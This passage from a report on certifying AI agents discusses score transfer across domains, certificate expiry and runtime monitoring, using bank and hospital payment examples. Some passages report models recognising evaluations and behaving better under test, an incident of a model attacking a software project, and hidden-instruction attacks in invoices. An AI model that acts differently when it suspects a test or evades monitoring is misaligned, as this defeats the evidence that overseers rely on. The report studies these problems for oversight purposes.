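Another approach lets the agent give more than one answer. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) samples an agent's answer several times, ranks the answers by frequency and uses cases with known answers to work out how many of the top ones to keep. If ten runs on a failed payment give "closed account" seven times and "mistyped number" three times, and the calibration calls for two answers, an employee gets both and has to choose. But the same threshold applies to every payment, so even one on which all ten runs agree comes with a flag. Such guarantees also usually hold on average over cases like those used for calibration, so the right cause could be among the answers for 95% of all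 payments and still be missing for most closed accounts.

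## Whether a score holds outside the domain where it was measured

Bank B and the hospital's billing office both want to use what bank A's certificate shows. To do so, they need an argument along these lines:

1. The agent was reliable at bank A.
2. Its reliability belongs to the agent, and not to the pairing of the agent with bank A's work.
3. The new setting poses the same kinds of task and the same kinds of fault.
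4. Therefore the agent will be reliable in the new setting.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the certificate is evidence only for the claim about bank A. Someone has to check the other premises, and the results may differ between bank B and the hospital. Bank B's failed payments are probably much like bank A's, although its payment system is different. The hospital may have little in common with bank A except the term "failed payment".

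### When only the mix of cases changes

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats an evaluation as two random draws: a task from a population of tasks, then a run of the agent on that task. A score is therefore an average over one population of tasks, and it may change for another population even if the agent behaves exactly as before.

If the certificate gives a success rate for each type of task, bank B can recalculate the average for its own work:

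reliability in B = sum over task types of (share of that type in B × success rate on that type)

Suppose the agent succeeds on 99% of routine cases and 80% of cases in which two records disagree, for example about the customer's account number.

| Mix of cases in the new setting | Calculation | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% routine, 10% conflicting | 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 80% | 97.1% |
| 50% routine, 50% conflicting | 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 80% | 89.5% |
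| 40% routine, 40% conflicting, 20% untested | 0.4 × 99% + 0.4 × 80% + 0.2 × unknown | 71.6% to 91.6% |

With 10,000 payments a month, the change from the top row to the middle one raises the number of errors from 290 to 1,050.

The rule is valid only if the agent's success rate on each type of case stays the same in the new domain and the tester covered every type. The bottom row might describe the hospital if a fifth of its cases are claims that an insurer has rejected. Bank A never had such cases, so the agent's success rate on them could be anything from 0 to 100%.

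The hospital can make some decisions even with a range this wide. If it requires a 95% success rate, it can turn the agent down without further tests, because even perfect handling of the rejected claims would bring the total to only 91.6%. If it requires 85%, the agent has to succeed on at least 67% of the rejected claims, and the hospital needs to test it only on those.

Reweighting can also magnify the effect of uncertainty about rare cases on the overall success rate. Suppose only 50 of the 500 cases in bank A's test were conflicting, and the agent got 40 of them right. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate on conflicting cases runs from about 67% to 89%. At bank A, this uncertainty shifts the overall rate by only about one percentage point either way. At a bank where half the cases are conflicting, the overall rate could be from 83% to 94%. A certificate should therefore give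 the number of cases of each type as well as the success rate.

The types also have to be narrow enough. In *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark of network configuration tasks, broad categories explained only 1.5–7.7% of the variation in scores, while subcategories and task templates together explained a median of 37.5%. At bank A, "conflicting" might cover misspelled surnames, where the agent succeeds 95% of the time, and merged accounts, where it succeeds 35% of the time. If three-quarters of bank A's conflicting cases are misspellings, the agent's average is 80%. At a second bank, where three-quarters are merged accounts, the average is 50%, but a buyer there who knew only bank A's score for the broad category would still expect 80%.

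### How much of a score belongs to the agent

Suppose agent X succeeds on 95% of payments and 85% of insurance claims, while agent Y succeeds on 90% and 80%. Both do worse on claims, but X leads by five points on each task, so the hospital could use the payments results to choose the better agent for claims. If Y instead succeeded on 95% of claims, the hospital would choose the wrong agent by relying on the payments results. Statisticians call a lead that persists across tasks an agent effect, and one that depends on the task an agent-task interaction. Pan and colleagues recommend checking which of the two a test result reflects.

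Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, made this separation for 29,923 attempts at tasks in nine benchmarks. The data covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds (another name for harnesses). They estimated what share of the variation in scores reflects differences that would persist under new conditions:

| What the ranking compares | Share that would persist |
|---|---|
| Complete systems, on new tasks from the same benchmark | 94–99% |
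| Models across varied agent work, judged from one benchmark | About 44% |
| The same, with an equal number of tasks spread over nine benchmarks | About 75% |

If we work backwards through the formula, the last two rows imply that models' benchmark-specific advantages vary about as much as their general ability. A good result at bank A is therefore strong evidence that the agent will do well compared with other agents on more of bank A's work, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

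Adding more tasks from the same benchmark helps little. On one web-browsing benchmark, unlimited further tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of scaffold. Hardy and colleagues also found that absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. Bank B needs an absolute score because it wants to know how many payments will go wrong, not only which agent is best.

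In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a smaller study of 555 business tasks, GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B both scored 64.32% overall. Nemotron was fairly weak in most areas, whereas GPT-4.1 Nano succeeded on 81% of retail tasks and 32% of customer-support tasks. A support department that relied on a certificate based on GPT-4.1 Nano's retail results would have greatly overestimated the model's success on support tasks.

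Consistency can depend on the task too. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) ran each of its analytical tasks three times and sorted the tasks into "go", "divert" and "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash was inconsistent on the "stop" tasks and more consistent on the "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was the reverse. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right in all three attempts, so the difficulty there seems to come mostly from the tasks.

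Rabanser and colleagues also found that, over successive models, reliability improved moderately in τ-bench's customer-service work but hardly at all in GAIA's open-ended tasks. Newer models were better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent ones were worse. However, each benchmark used different scaffold software, which may partly explain these differences.

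Some of an agent's reliability seems to carry over from one domain to another. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated the same 50 tasks under the same conditions, and the share of tasks with unstable results ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet. But even Sonnet's instability was concentrated in certain tasks. In a larger set of 87, its score barely changed on the median task but changed a great deal on about a quarter of them.

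*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.933 between seven areas of judged conversation. This is the highest figure for transfer, but it comes from comparing three or four models at a time within one developer's range. If a developer's larger models usually beat its smaller ones, the correlation will be close to 1 in almost any area, so the figure doesn't help bank B choose between two similar agents.

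No published study appears to correlate agents' consistency or fault tolerance in one domain with the same agents' results in another. *EVA-Bench* (2026) comes close. It tests voice agents in customer service, IT support and human resources, runs each task five times, and publishes the spread of every measure, including pass^k, across the three domains. The spread shows how much one agent's results vary across domains, but not whether the most consistent agent in one domain is also the most consistent in another.

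### What changes when the agent moves

Even if an agent's reliability depended only on the agent itself, the agent might not be the same at bank B. Bank B will connect the product to other tools and records, which makes it a different deployment.

The scaffold can have a large effect on an agent's score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on reproducing the results of scientific papers from the published code. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 94.9% of tasks with the Codex CLI scaffold but only 51.3% with CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% with CORE-Agent, so that scaffold is not worse for every model. Hardy and colleagues found that a scaffold can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its overall score. If bank B's software did this, the bank would send the wrong cases to its clerks even though the agent's overall score had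 not changed.

The information in the agent's instructions may matter more than the model. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), the amount of information about the task had the largest effect on scores in all four tasks, well ahead of the choice of model. If bank A's staff wrote good notes on each rejection code and bank B's did not, the agent may be much less reliable at bank B.

### Safe behaviour and competence

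An agent may learn to do new tasks without learning to do them safely. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a teacher who avoided and handled risks or one who ignored them. The agents included a simulated drone and a language model doing customer-management work. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but on new tasks the agents copied the safe teacher much less accurately than the other one.

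The researchers also give a mathematical reason, proved for a simple control system. In many cases, a small change in the task changes the best safe behaviour more than it changes the best behaviour that ignores safety. Payments may be similar. The steps for drafting a payment are nearly the same for every customer, but whether it is safe to send one depends on fraud holds, court orders and who is allowed to act for whom. But the experiments concern how agents learn from demonstrations, so they do not measure how often a certified agent would break a rule at a new bank.

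*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports better transfer under narrower conditions. Training a model not to take profitable but forbidden actions still reduced violations when the names, documents and tools in the scenario changed, and when the permissions were reworded or their extent changed. In the scenario with new names and tools, the mechanics and the meaning of the permissions stayed the same. The same might be true of the move to bank B, if its approval rules are bank A's rules in other words. At the hospital, a payment may need the consent of a patient, an insurer or both, so the permissions mean something else.

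These studies suggest that a buyer using an agent in a new domain should rely less on its clean record on prohibited actions than on its success rate. The clean record is also harder to check there, because testing for rare violations takes thousands of new cases, while a modest number is enough to check a success rate.

### How to tell whether two domains are alike

The best evidence that success can transfer also comes from Nadgir and colleagues. Their main benchmark covers computer science, medicine and social science. They built a second set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, in which agents still had to install the code, run it and report the result. Twelve agents scored between 84% and 100% on the new set. They had scored 92–97% on the main benchmark, except for two older models, which had scored 85–87%.

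This result is encouraging, but it rests on only 19 tasks. An agent that solved 16 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from 62% to 95%. The researchers also looked for faulty tasks among those the 12 agents had failed, and removed five, which may have raised the scores a little. The study shows that a change of subject matter need not lower an agent's score when the structure of the work stays the same. Handling failed payments probably has the same structure at bank A and bank B. Handling a patient's declined card may be similar, but handling a claim rejected by an insurer, with its medical codes and appeal deadlines, probably isn't.

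Similarity between domains is hard to judge by eye. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trained a tool to estimate an agent's chance of success in one domain and applied it unchanged in others. After training on a broad academic test, the tool worked well on StrategyQA, a question set from a different domain, but did worse on two sets of reasoning problems that had looked much closer to the training data.

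Transfer may also work in only one direction. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used records of models' work in one field to predict their ability in another. Records of coding and cybersecurity work predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as records from those fields did. Predictions in the other direction were poor. The error in predicting coding ability from mathematics records was 18 times the error in predicting it from coding records. Long, tool-based work may therefore be better evidence of ability in simpler work than the reverse. If this holds for office agents, a certificate earned on the hospital's rejected claims might be more useful to bank B than bank A's certificate is to the hospital.

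For a score to hold in a new domain, the faults there have to match those in the test, as well as the tasks. An agent that copes with bank A's brief timeouts may not cope with bank B's outdated records. The chance of recovering may also differ. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that the share of failed runs that could still have reached the right result differed significantly between two domains of the same customer-service benchmark.

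Bank B can avoid much of this guesswork by running a small sample of its own cases, though this will reliably reveal only a large drop in the success rate. If the 80% success rate on conflicting cases has fallen to 60% at bank B, a sample of about 40 such cases gives it roughly an 80% chance of noticing. For the same chance of noticing a fall to 75%, it would need more than 500 cases.

### From the test to production

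Live work is also a new domain, even at bank A. One common difference is length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested how success changes as a task requires more dependent steps. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell geometrically, as it would if each step had the same chance of going wrong. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete 90% of ten-step tasks but only 61% of 50-step tasks. If the certification body tested ten-step payments and the difficult live ones take 50 steps, the agent could fail far more often even if it is just as accurate at each step.

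Model rankings can also change with task length. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on short tasks, with a 94.9% success rate, but fourth on very long ones, with 66.7%. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were almost level on short tasks, but Llama led by 20 percentage points on very long ones. Testers should therefore treat long and short cases as separate types when they reweight a result.

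Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a scenario in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) also reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. A clean record alone cannot distinguish an agent that has become safer from one that behaves well because it suspects a test.

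The upper bound of 1.0% after 300 clean runs assumes that the agent cannot tell those runs from real work. If it recognises 80% of the tests and never misbehaves in those, only 60 runs are informative and the bound rises to 4.9%. If it recognises every test, the record gives no bound for live work.

This probably matters more for prohibited actions than for ordinary mistakes. An agent that cannot interpret a rejection code will misread it whether or not it suspects a test, though it might take more care if it does. A tester can reduce the problem by using real records, ordinary working hours and the bank's own tools, and by mixing test cases into the live queue with the final payment blocked. The tester could then compare the results with those from an obvious test to see whether the agent behaves differently. This comparison would not catch an agent that also recognises the disguised cases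 as tests.

Little field data exists on how large the gap between tests and production usually is. Pan and colleagues note that most recent studies of agent failures use simulated tasks or faults the researchers made up, while collections of real incidents rarely record how much work the agents did. Fifty incidents would be very few in a million payments but very many in a thousand. Bank A could estimate its agent's error rate by counting the payments the agent handles and the errors staff later find, but it isn't obliged to show the result to bank B.

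### Chains of certified agents

Suppose bank B uses one agent to read customers' messages, a second to resolve the payment and a third to check the draft. Each has a certificate showing a 95% success rate. If the failures are independent and all three agents must succeed, the chain succeeds 0.95³, or about 86%, of the time.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the assumption that agents fail independently. They ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another, and scored the results with fixed rules rather than an AI judge. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions in which either failed. Using a different model for one of the agents significantly reduced this overlap, but choosing that model from another company made no significant further difference.

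Whether overlapping failures help or hurt depends on how the agents work together. The table is for two agents that each fail 5% of the time.

| How the failures coincide | Both agents succeed | Both agents fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 90.0% | 0% |
| Independently | 90.3% | 0.25% |
| As in the same-model experiment | 94.7% | 4.7% |

The overlap is an advantage if the work needs both agents to succeed, but a serious problem if the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes. In that case, the bank would expect an error to get past both agents in 0.25% of cases and would see about 19 times as many. The 90% overlap comes from one model and one kind of handoff, so other pairs may differ. But bank B cannot tell from the agents' separate certificates which row applies, because no one tested the agents together.

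A bank can calculate a lower limit on the chance that all its agents succeed, without assuming anything about how their failures overlap, by adding up the failure rates and subtracting the total from 100%. Three agents that each fail 5% of the time succeed together at least 85% of the time. The limit soon becomes useless for less reliable agents, and it is zero for four agents that each succeed 75% of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues tighten it by measuring how often the agents succeed and fail on the same work. For one four-stage chain, adding more of these joint measurements raised the guaranteed success rate from 25% to 41%. They also prove that fitting a standard statistical model of the overlap can make a certificate worse as data accumulate, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

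A chain also changes what each agent receives. The tester at bank A gave the payments agent bank records, but at bank B the agent gets another agent's summary of a customer's message. If the summary reads "customer confirmed new account number" when the customer only mentioned one, the payments agent may do everything right and still draft a payment to the wrong account. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls this reliance on earlier agents' outputs "propagated trust". In its example from software development, an assumption that was harmless while agents discussed a design causes problems once another agent has written code based on it.

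Longer chains can also weaken permissions. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which breaches of authorisation increased as agents passed work down through more levels, even where the agents completed more of the tasks. They recommend checking each consequential action against the original authorisation rather than a summary from an earlier handoff. Under Hsu and colleagues' proposal, a Profile for several agents would record how they are connected, who may delegate what, and how credentials pass between them. Bank B would then need to certify the chain as one deployment. The separate certificates could still help it choose the parts and decide which handoffs to test most.

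### How far a certificate should reach

The strictest view is that a certificate should apply only to the domain where the agent was tested. Under the Profile that Hsu and colleagues propose, the certified claim no longer applies once the agent goes outside any part of its operating boundary. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would apply a similar limit to individual tasks, so that permission to compare products does not become permission to pay for them. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that broad claims about an agent's safety need evidence from a very wide range of situations, because a few severe lapses can change the overall judgement.

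*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that no agent in a formally defined class can keep the same failure rate over every possible goal when goals may be arbitrarily long. It also shows that an observer can accurately reconstruct an agent's model of its environment only for the parts that tests have covered. The proof supports describing an agent's competence part by part, though it does not give a failure rate for payments.

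Under the strict view, every buyer has to start testing from scratch. A hospital billing office that cannot afford its own tests would either go without the agent or buy it on trust. Buyers would also be discarding information, since the evidence from Hardy and colleagues suggests that a fair part of a model's standing carries over from one kind of work to another.

A second approach is to reuse evidence about components. Hsu and colleagues accept shared catalogues of tested capabilities as evidence for a new Profile, as long as each deployment still gets its own Profile. Reusing evidence works best for ordinary software. If tests show that the payment system ignores a repeated request with the same identifier, that result should hold at bank B for the same version and settings, whatever the payments are for.

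Reusing a score works less well when the value of what it measures depends on the task. *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measured how much each stored skill contributed to an agent's score. One skill for adding to memory raised the score by 0.084 in its original domain, but had an estimated effect of −0.035 in another. The second estimate is too uncertain to show harm, but the benefit did not carry over. Success rates for each type of task fall between scores that carry over and scores that don't, and are worth reusing only after the buyer has checked a sample.

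The other extreme is a general trust score that applies wherever the agent is used. Such a score is convenient, and there is evidence that rankings partly hold across benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues found that a model score pooled over nine benchmarks had a mean rank correlation of 0.79 with four outside benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for a plain average. Three of those comparisons used only six or seven models. Even with a good ranking, the hospital would not know how many claims the agent will mishandle.

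For now, reusing evidence about components seems the best supported of the three, provided it is accompanied by a sample from the new setting. A pooled score is reasonable for shortlisting. For prohibited actions, the strict view is safer unless software blocks the action in both settings.

### A study that could decide between them

A useful study would run perhaps 30 agents in each of six domains, including payments and medical billing. It should combine the same models with several scaffolds, because *The Horizon Gap* (2026) found no controlled comparison that separates a model's ability on long tasks from what its scaffold adds. Each agent would do each task several times, with and without faults introduced from the same list, so that the study measured consistency and recovery as well as success.

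Before looking at the results for a new domain, the researchers would predict them in three ways:

- **From no evidence about the individual agent:** use the average result of other agents in the new domain.
- **From evidence by task type:** reweight the agent's success rates from the old domain to the new mix.
- **From a general score:** adjust the new domain's average by how far the agent is above or below average elsewhere.

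If neither of the last two methods clearly beat the average, the strict view would be right. If reweighting did best, certificates should carry results by task type. If the general score did as well as reweighting, those separate results would not be worth collecting. The answer might differ between measures. For example, success rates might carry over to other domains even if fault tolerance did not.

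The researchers should compare errors in percentage points as well as rankings. In *GAUGE* (2026), the ranking of agents was weaker for airline tasks than for retail tasks, largely because the airline scores covered a range less than half as wide. A low correlation between domains can therefore mean that the agents are nearly equal rather than that their reliability fails to transfer.

People would also need to grade a sample in every domain. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared AI judges with human graders. On two safety measures, the judges' scores differed from the humans' by a factor of more than four in telecoms but at most 1.75 in retail. Without human grades, a change in the judge's accuracy could look like a change in the agent's.

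The cost looks manageable. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a reduced version of their nine-benchmark set, with about 14 tasks per benchmark, would cost $8,144 to run once. Four runs under each of four conditions would cost about $130,000, excluding human graders and the building of tasks for payments and billing. The study would still be too small to measure rare violations, and its agents might recognise the tests. To cover production as well, at least some participating organisations would have to count live cases and errors for several months and let the researchers compare the counts with the predictions.

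## How long a certificate stays valid

Suppose bank A receives its certificate on 1 June and every statement in it is true. By the end of the month, some of those statements may have become false for any of three reasons.

The agent may have changed because the supplier switched to a new model, reworded the instructions or added a tool, or because an administrator at bank A widened the agent's permissions.

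The agent's surroundings may have changed. Suppose it still succeeds on 99% of routine cases and 80% of cases with conflicting records, but bank A takes over a smaller bank, and the share of conflicting cases rises from 10% to 30%. The overall success rate falls from 97.1% to 93.3%. With 10,000 payments a month, errors rise from 290 to 670 a month.

Finally, the threats may have changed. If someone publishes a new way to hide instructions in an invoice, the agent still resists the attacks in the original test, but attackers can now use one that the test didn't cover.

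### Changes under an unchanged name

Bank A may not notice a change to the agent if the model runs on somebody else's computers, because providers update models without renaming them (Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name was the same in both tests, but the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

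Identifying a model by a dated version name should be safer, but it may not be enough. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run on the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026, eight times each month. The main measure averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The researchers checked that the model name and procedure were identical and concluded that only an unannounced update could plausibly explain the difference. They may be right, but a fault in the test software could also produce eight exact zeros. They describe the result as one documented case, not a general law.

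*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found smaller changes in a manual trial of several Claude models. Some versions returned errors or empty data where others had completed the task, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change may be the cause, but a single failure could also be ordinary variation between runs.

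Kaplan's experiments show how a test can miss a change. He trained two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasons before it answers. Even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice. When he switched the reasoning off, it behaved worse as the harmful share increased. He altered these chat models on purpose, so the results don't show how often a provider's update has this effect, but they are a reason to include the reasoning setting in the description of the agent. If bank A shortens the reasoning to save money, it is no longer running the agent that the tester examined, even though the model's name and weights are the same.

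### Four ways to limit a certificate's life

A scheme can give the certificate an expiry date, tie it to exact versions, list the changes that end it, or monitor the agent continuously.

| Remedy | If the agent changes | If the surroundings change | If the threats change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | Catches it at the next full test | Catches it if the next test uses recent cases | Catches it if the next test includes new attacks |
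| Exact version binding | Catches it at once, if the version number changes too | Misses it | Misses it |
| Invalidation triggers | Catch it if the change is on the list and someone reports it | Same | Same |
| Continuous monitoring | Catches it once enough errors have come to light | Same | Catches attacks that leave a trace |

An expiry date triggers a retest even if nobody knows that anything has changed, but only after a delay. If an unnoticed change is equally likely on any day, a one-month certificate will be out of date for half a month on average before the next test. At bank A, the agent would handle about 5,000 payments in that time. With quarterly retests, as under the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, it would handle about 15,000.

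The Agent Reliability Profile combines an expiry date with triggers. Hsu and colleagues use a one-month limit in their draft's examples but give no evidence for it. In a footnote, they suggest revoking every Profile after a set number of days unless someone reasserts or revalidates it. Of the two, only revalidation could reveal a change that the agent's owner doesn't already know about.

The triggers make up the Profile's *invalidation list*, a machine-readable statement of which changes void the Profile, which call for partial retesting and which are cosmetic. According to Hsu and colleagues, these changes ordinarily void a Profile:

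- a new operational design domain
- a new class of action with more serious consequences
- the removal of a critical control
- new access, or a new owner
- new paths for delegating work between agents
- a change to the model or harness that can alter tested behaviour

Most of these are decisions by the bank or its supplier. The list doesn't mention newly published attacks, and it covers a shift in the mix of payments only if someone decides the shift counts as a new domain. Bank A could add both. For example, the certificate could lapse if conflicting records exceed 20% of cases in any week, or if a named security body publishes an attack on agents that read invoices.

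### Strict and loose version binding

Under the Trust Certificate that Tuan and Sanyal propose, any change to the agent's code or model invalidates the certificate. This rule is clear and easy for software to check, but it can leave the agent without a valid certificate for much of the year. If a retest takes two weeks, bank A has a valid certificate only half the time when the supplier changes something every four weeks, and never when the supplier changes something every two weeks.

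*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a similarly strict rule for new model versions. The bank suspends the agent, discards the record of normal behaviour that its monitoring software uses for comparison, revalidates the agent to build a new record, and only then reinstates it. The bank cannot waive these steps for agents in the top two risk tiers. The paper's reason is that comparing a new model with the old model's record could produce false alarms or, worse, false reassurance.

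Strict binding also gives the bank a reason to put off improvements. Suppose the supplier releases a fix for a new invoice attack. Installing the fix voids the certificate, so a bank that wants to keep its certificate may stay exposed to the attack for longer than a bank that has none.

Loose binding avoids these interruptions. The certificate might cover "version 4 of the product", including minor updates, or stay valid until a change that can alter the tested behaviour. But without running tests, nobody can be sure that a model update hasn't changed the agent's behaviour, so the supplier has to guess whether to test. If it skips the tests and the behaviour has changed, bank B relies on a certificate that describes how the agent behaved before the update.

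Keeping the old version available during the retest avoids much of the dilemma. Bank A keeps running the certified version while the tester examines the new one, then switches once the new certificate is ready. The supplier then has to support two versions, and the model's developer has to keep the old one running. For a serious security fix, the bank may still have to switch at once and run the new version uncertified until the retest is finished. This approach also requires each version name to always refer to the same software, which hardware-backed evidence of what is running might eventually help to confirm.

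### What to retest and who decides

A full retest after every change would be wasteful. The table shows how bank A's certificate might treat six changes. The classification is invented.

| Change | Effect on the certificate | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or reasoning setting | Suspended | Everything |
| New tool that edits customers' addresses | Suspended | The tool, the prohibited actions and a sample of other work |
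| New rejection code in the payment network | Valid, except for payments with that code | Payments with that code |
| New attack using invoices | Claim about resisting attacks suspended | The attack and variants of it |
| Lower cap on draft payments | Valid | Whether the cap works |
| Corrected spelling in a log's headings | None | Nothing |

A partial retest is easiest to justify for ordinary software, because an engineer can trace which parts depend on the change. The effects of a model update are much harder to trace. Kaplan describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code also made it misbehave on unrelated questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) concludes that no single signal reliably predicts which individual answers an update will make worse. A tester who retests only the cases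 that seem likely to be affected may therefore miss answers that the update made worse.

Evidence about rare failures is especially hard to carry over. The original test may have included 300 clean runs, in which the agent never tried to release money, supporting a 95% upper bound of 1.0% on the rate of such attempts. If the tester makes only 50 runs with the new model and all are clean, the bound is 5.8%. Adding the old runs would lower the bound, but only by assuming that the update did not affect this behaviour.

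*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on two sets of cases. The first stays the same, so that the tester can compare versions. The second is fresh and contains different kinds of case, which makes it harder for a supplier to pass by tuning its agent to the first set. For the comparison, the paper proposes

D = probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

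where an outcome is a type of response, such as answering, escalating or authorising an action. If 40 of 500 old cases end differently after an update, D is 8%. Some of those changes may be improvements, so a person has to look at them. D also misses changes within an outcome. If both versions draft a payment but the new one picks the wrong account, the outcome counts as unchanged.

The tester also needs to run the old version twice on the same cases to see how often its results differ, which Kaplan calls a *null test*. He cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different result on a second try 2.8% of the time in one instance and 7.0% in another. If two runs of bank A's old version differ on 15 of the 500 cases, about 15 of the 40 differences probably have nothing to do with the update.

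RADE's measure compares consecutive versions, so it can also miss gradual change. Ten updates that each alter 1% of outcomes could together alter as much as 10%, with no single update looking important. The tester should therefore compare each new version with both the certified version and the previous one.

Someone still has to decide whether a change is material, and each candidate has drawbacks. The supplier knows most about the change but wants to keep selling. Bank A knows its settings but wants to keep the agent running, and it may never learn about a model update. A certification body is more independent, but it may earn a fee for each retest and cannot inspect every edit to a prompt. Hsu and colleagues leave open which changes need a full evaluation and which need only limited retesting.

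Settling as much as possible before issuing the certificate would probably be the most workable approach. The certification body would write the list into the certificate, the supplier's contract would require notice of every change, and bank A would apply the list. Any change not covered by the list would suspend the certificate until the certification body had classified that change. Relying parties could then judge whether the list was too lenient before trusting the certificate.

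### Checks at the moment of action

A certificate describes the agent as it was during the test, but a runtime check examines what the agent is trying to do now. SAFR, the reference model from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and its industry partners, applies such a check to each decision an agent makes before it is executed. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components, which share a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence.

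If the payments agent tries to draft a payment to a corrected account number, the *agent identity* component first checks that the request comes from a registered agent. The *controls repository* supplies the rules that apply, which may come from bank policy, regulation or the customer's instructions. The *disposition engine* compares the proposed action with those rules and selects one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. The *audit log* then records the decision in a form that would reveal tampering. Bank A might set its rules to execute small drafts automatically, escalate any draft to a changed account number and deny every attempt to release money.

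These rules still apply after a model update that nobody noticed. If the new model tries to release money, the check blocks the first attempt, without waiting for the next monthly test. But a wrong draft that breaks no rule still goes through. The certificate's error rates cover that kind of mistake, so bank A needs both the check and the certificate.

The two can also exchange information. Hsu and colleagues propose that the Profile state the boundary the runtime software enforces, and that the software's records supply evidence for the Profile and trigger its suspension. For example, if escalations rise from 2% to 6% of drafts in a week, bank A has a reason to retest even if the supplier has announced nothing. Bank A could also have the software escalate every action while the certificate is suspended.

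SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that industry participants have tested SAFR in areas including payments and treasury operations, but gives no results. Goh's *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026) reports that MAS also plans a common "know your agent" protocol for exchanges between customers' agents and financial institutions.

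### Why monitoring is difficult

Monitoring would ideally catch what the tests and rules miss. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) explains why it often does not. The report draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It collects problems that practitioners describe and does not measure how common they are.

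Several of these problems would affect bank A. The right answer often arrives late or not at all, so the bank may learn that an account number was wrong only when a customer complains. Logs are scattered across the systems of the bank, the supplier and the model's developer, and may contain personal data that the bank cannot legally share. Vendors release new features faster than staff can work out how to monitor them, and some models may behave differently when they detect monitoring.

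Even with good records, the bank has to choose a baseline and decide how large a deviation should trigger action. Suppose the agent normally gets 1% of drafts wrong and an update doubles that to 2%. If staff check 50 randomly chosen drafts a day and always recognise an error, they need about 900 checks, or 18 days, for an 80% chance of noticing the change with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That is slightly longer than the average half-month wait for the next monthly test. Monitoring would be much faster for a large change, or for one that software can detect in every case, such as an attempt to release money.

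Rao and colleagues also list questions that practitioners have not settled, including who should monitor, how often, and what should trigger a new evaluation. Bank B therefore learns very little from the words "continuous monitoring" alone on a certificate. The certificate would need to state what bank A checks, how many cases it samples, who reviews them and which result suspends the certificate.

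### A model update at bank A

Hsu and colleagues sketch how a model update would affect a payments agent much like bank A's. The vendor releases a new version, the change matches an entry on the invalidation list, and the Profile is suspended until a retest. The bank's governance committee sees this in its inventory the same day. The rest of this example is invented.

On 10 June the supplier replaces the model and withdraws the old one. The certification body suspends the certificate. The suspension does not switch off the agent, so bank A has to decide what the agent may still do. The bank lets it read records and suggest a diagnosis, while clerks make the corrections and draft the payments. This moves the agent from tier T2 to T0, and the runtime check enforces this by denying every attempt to write to a system.

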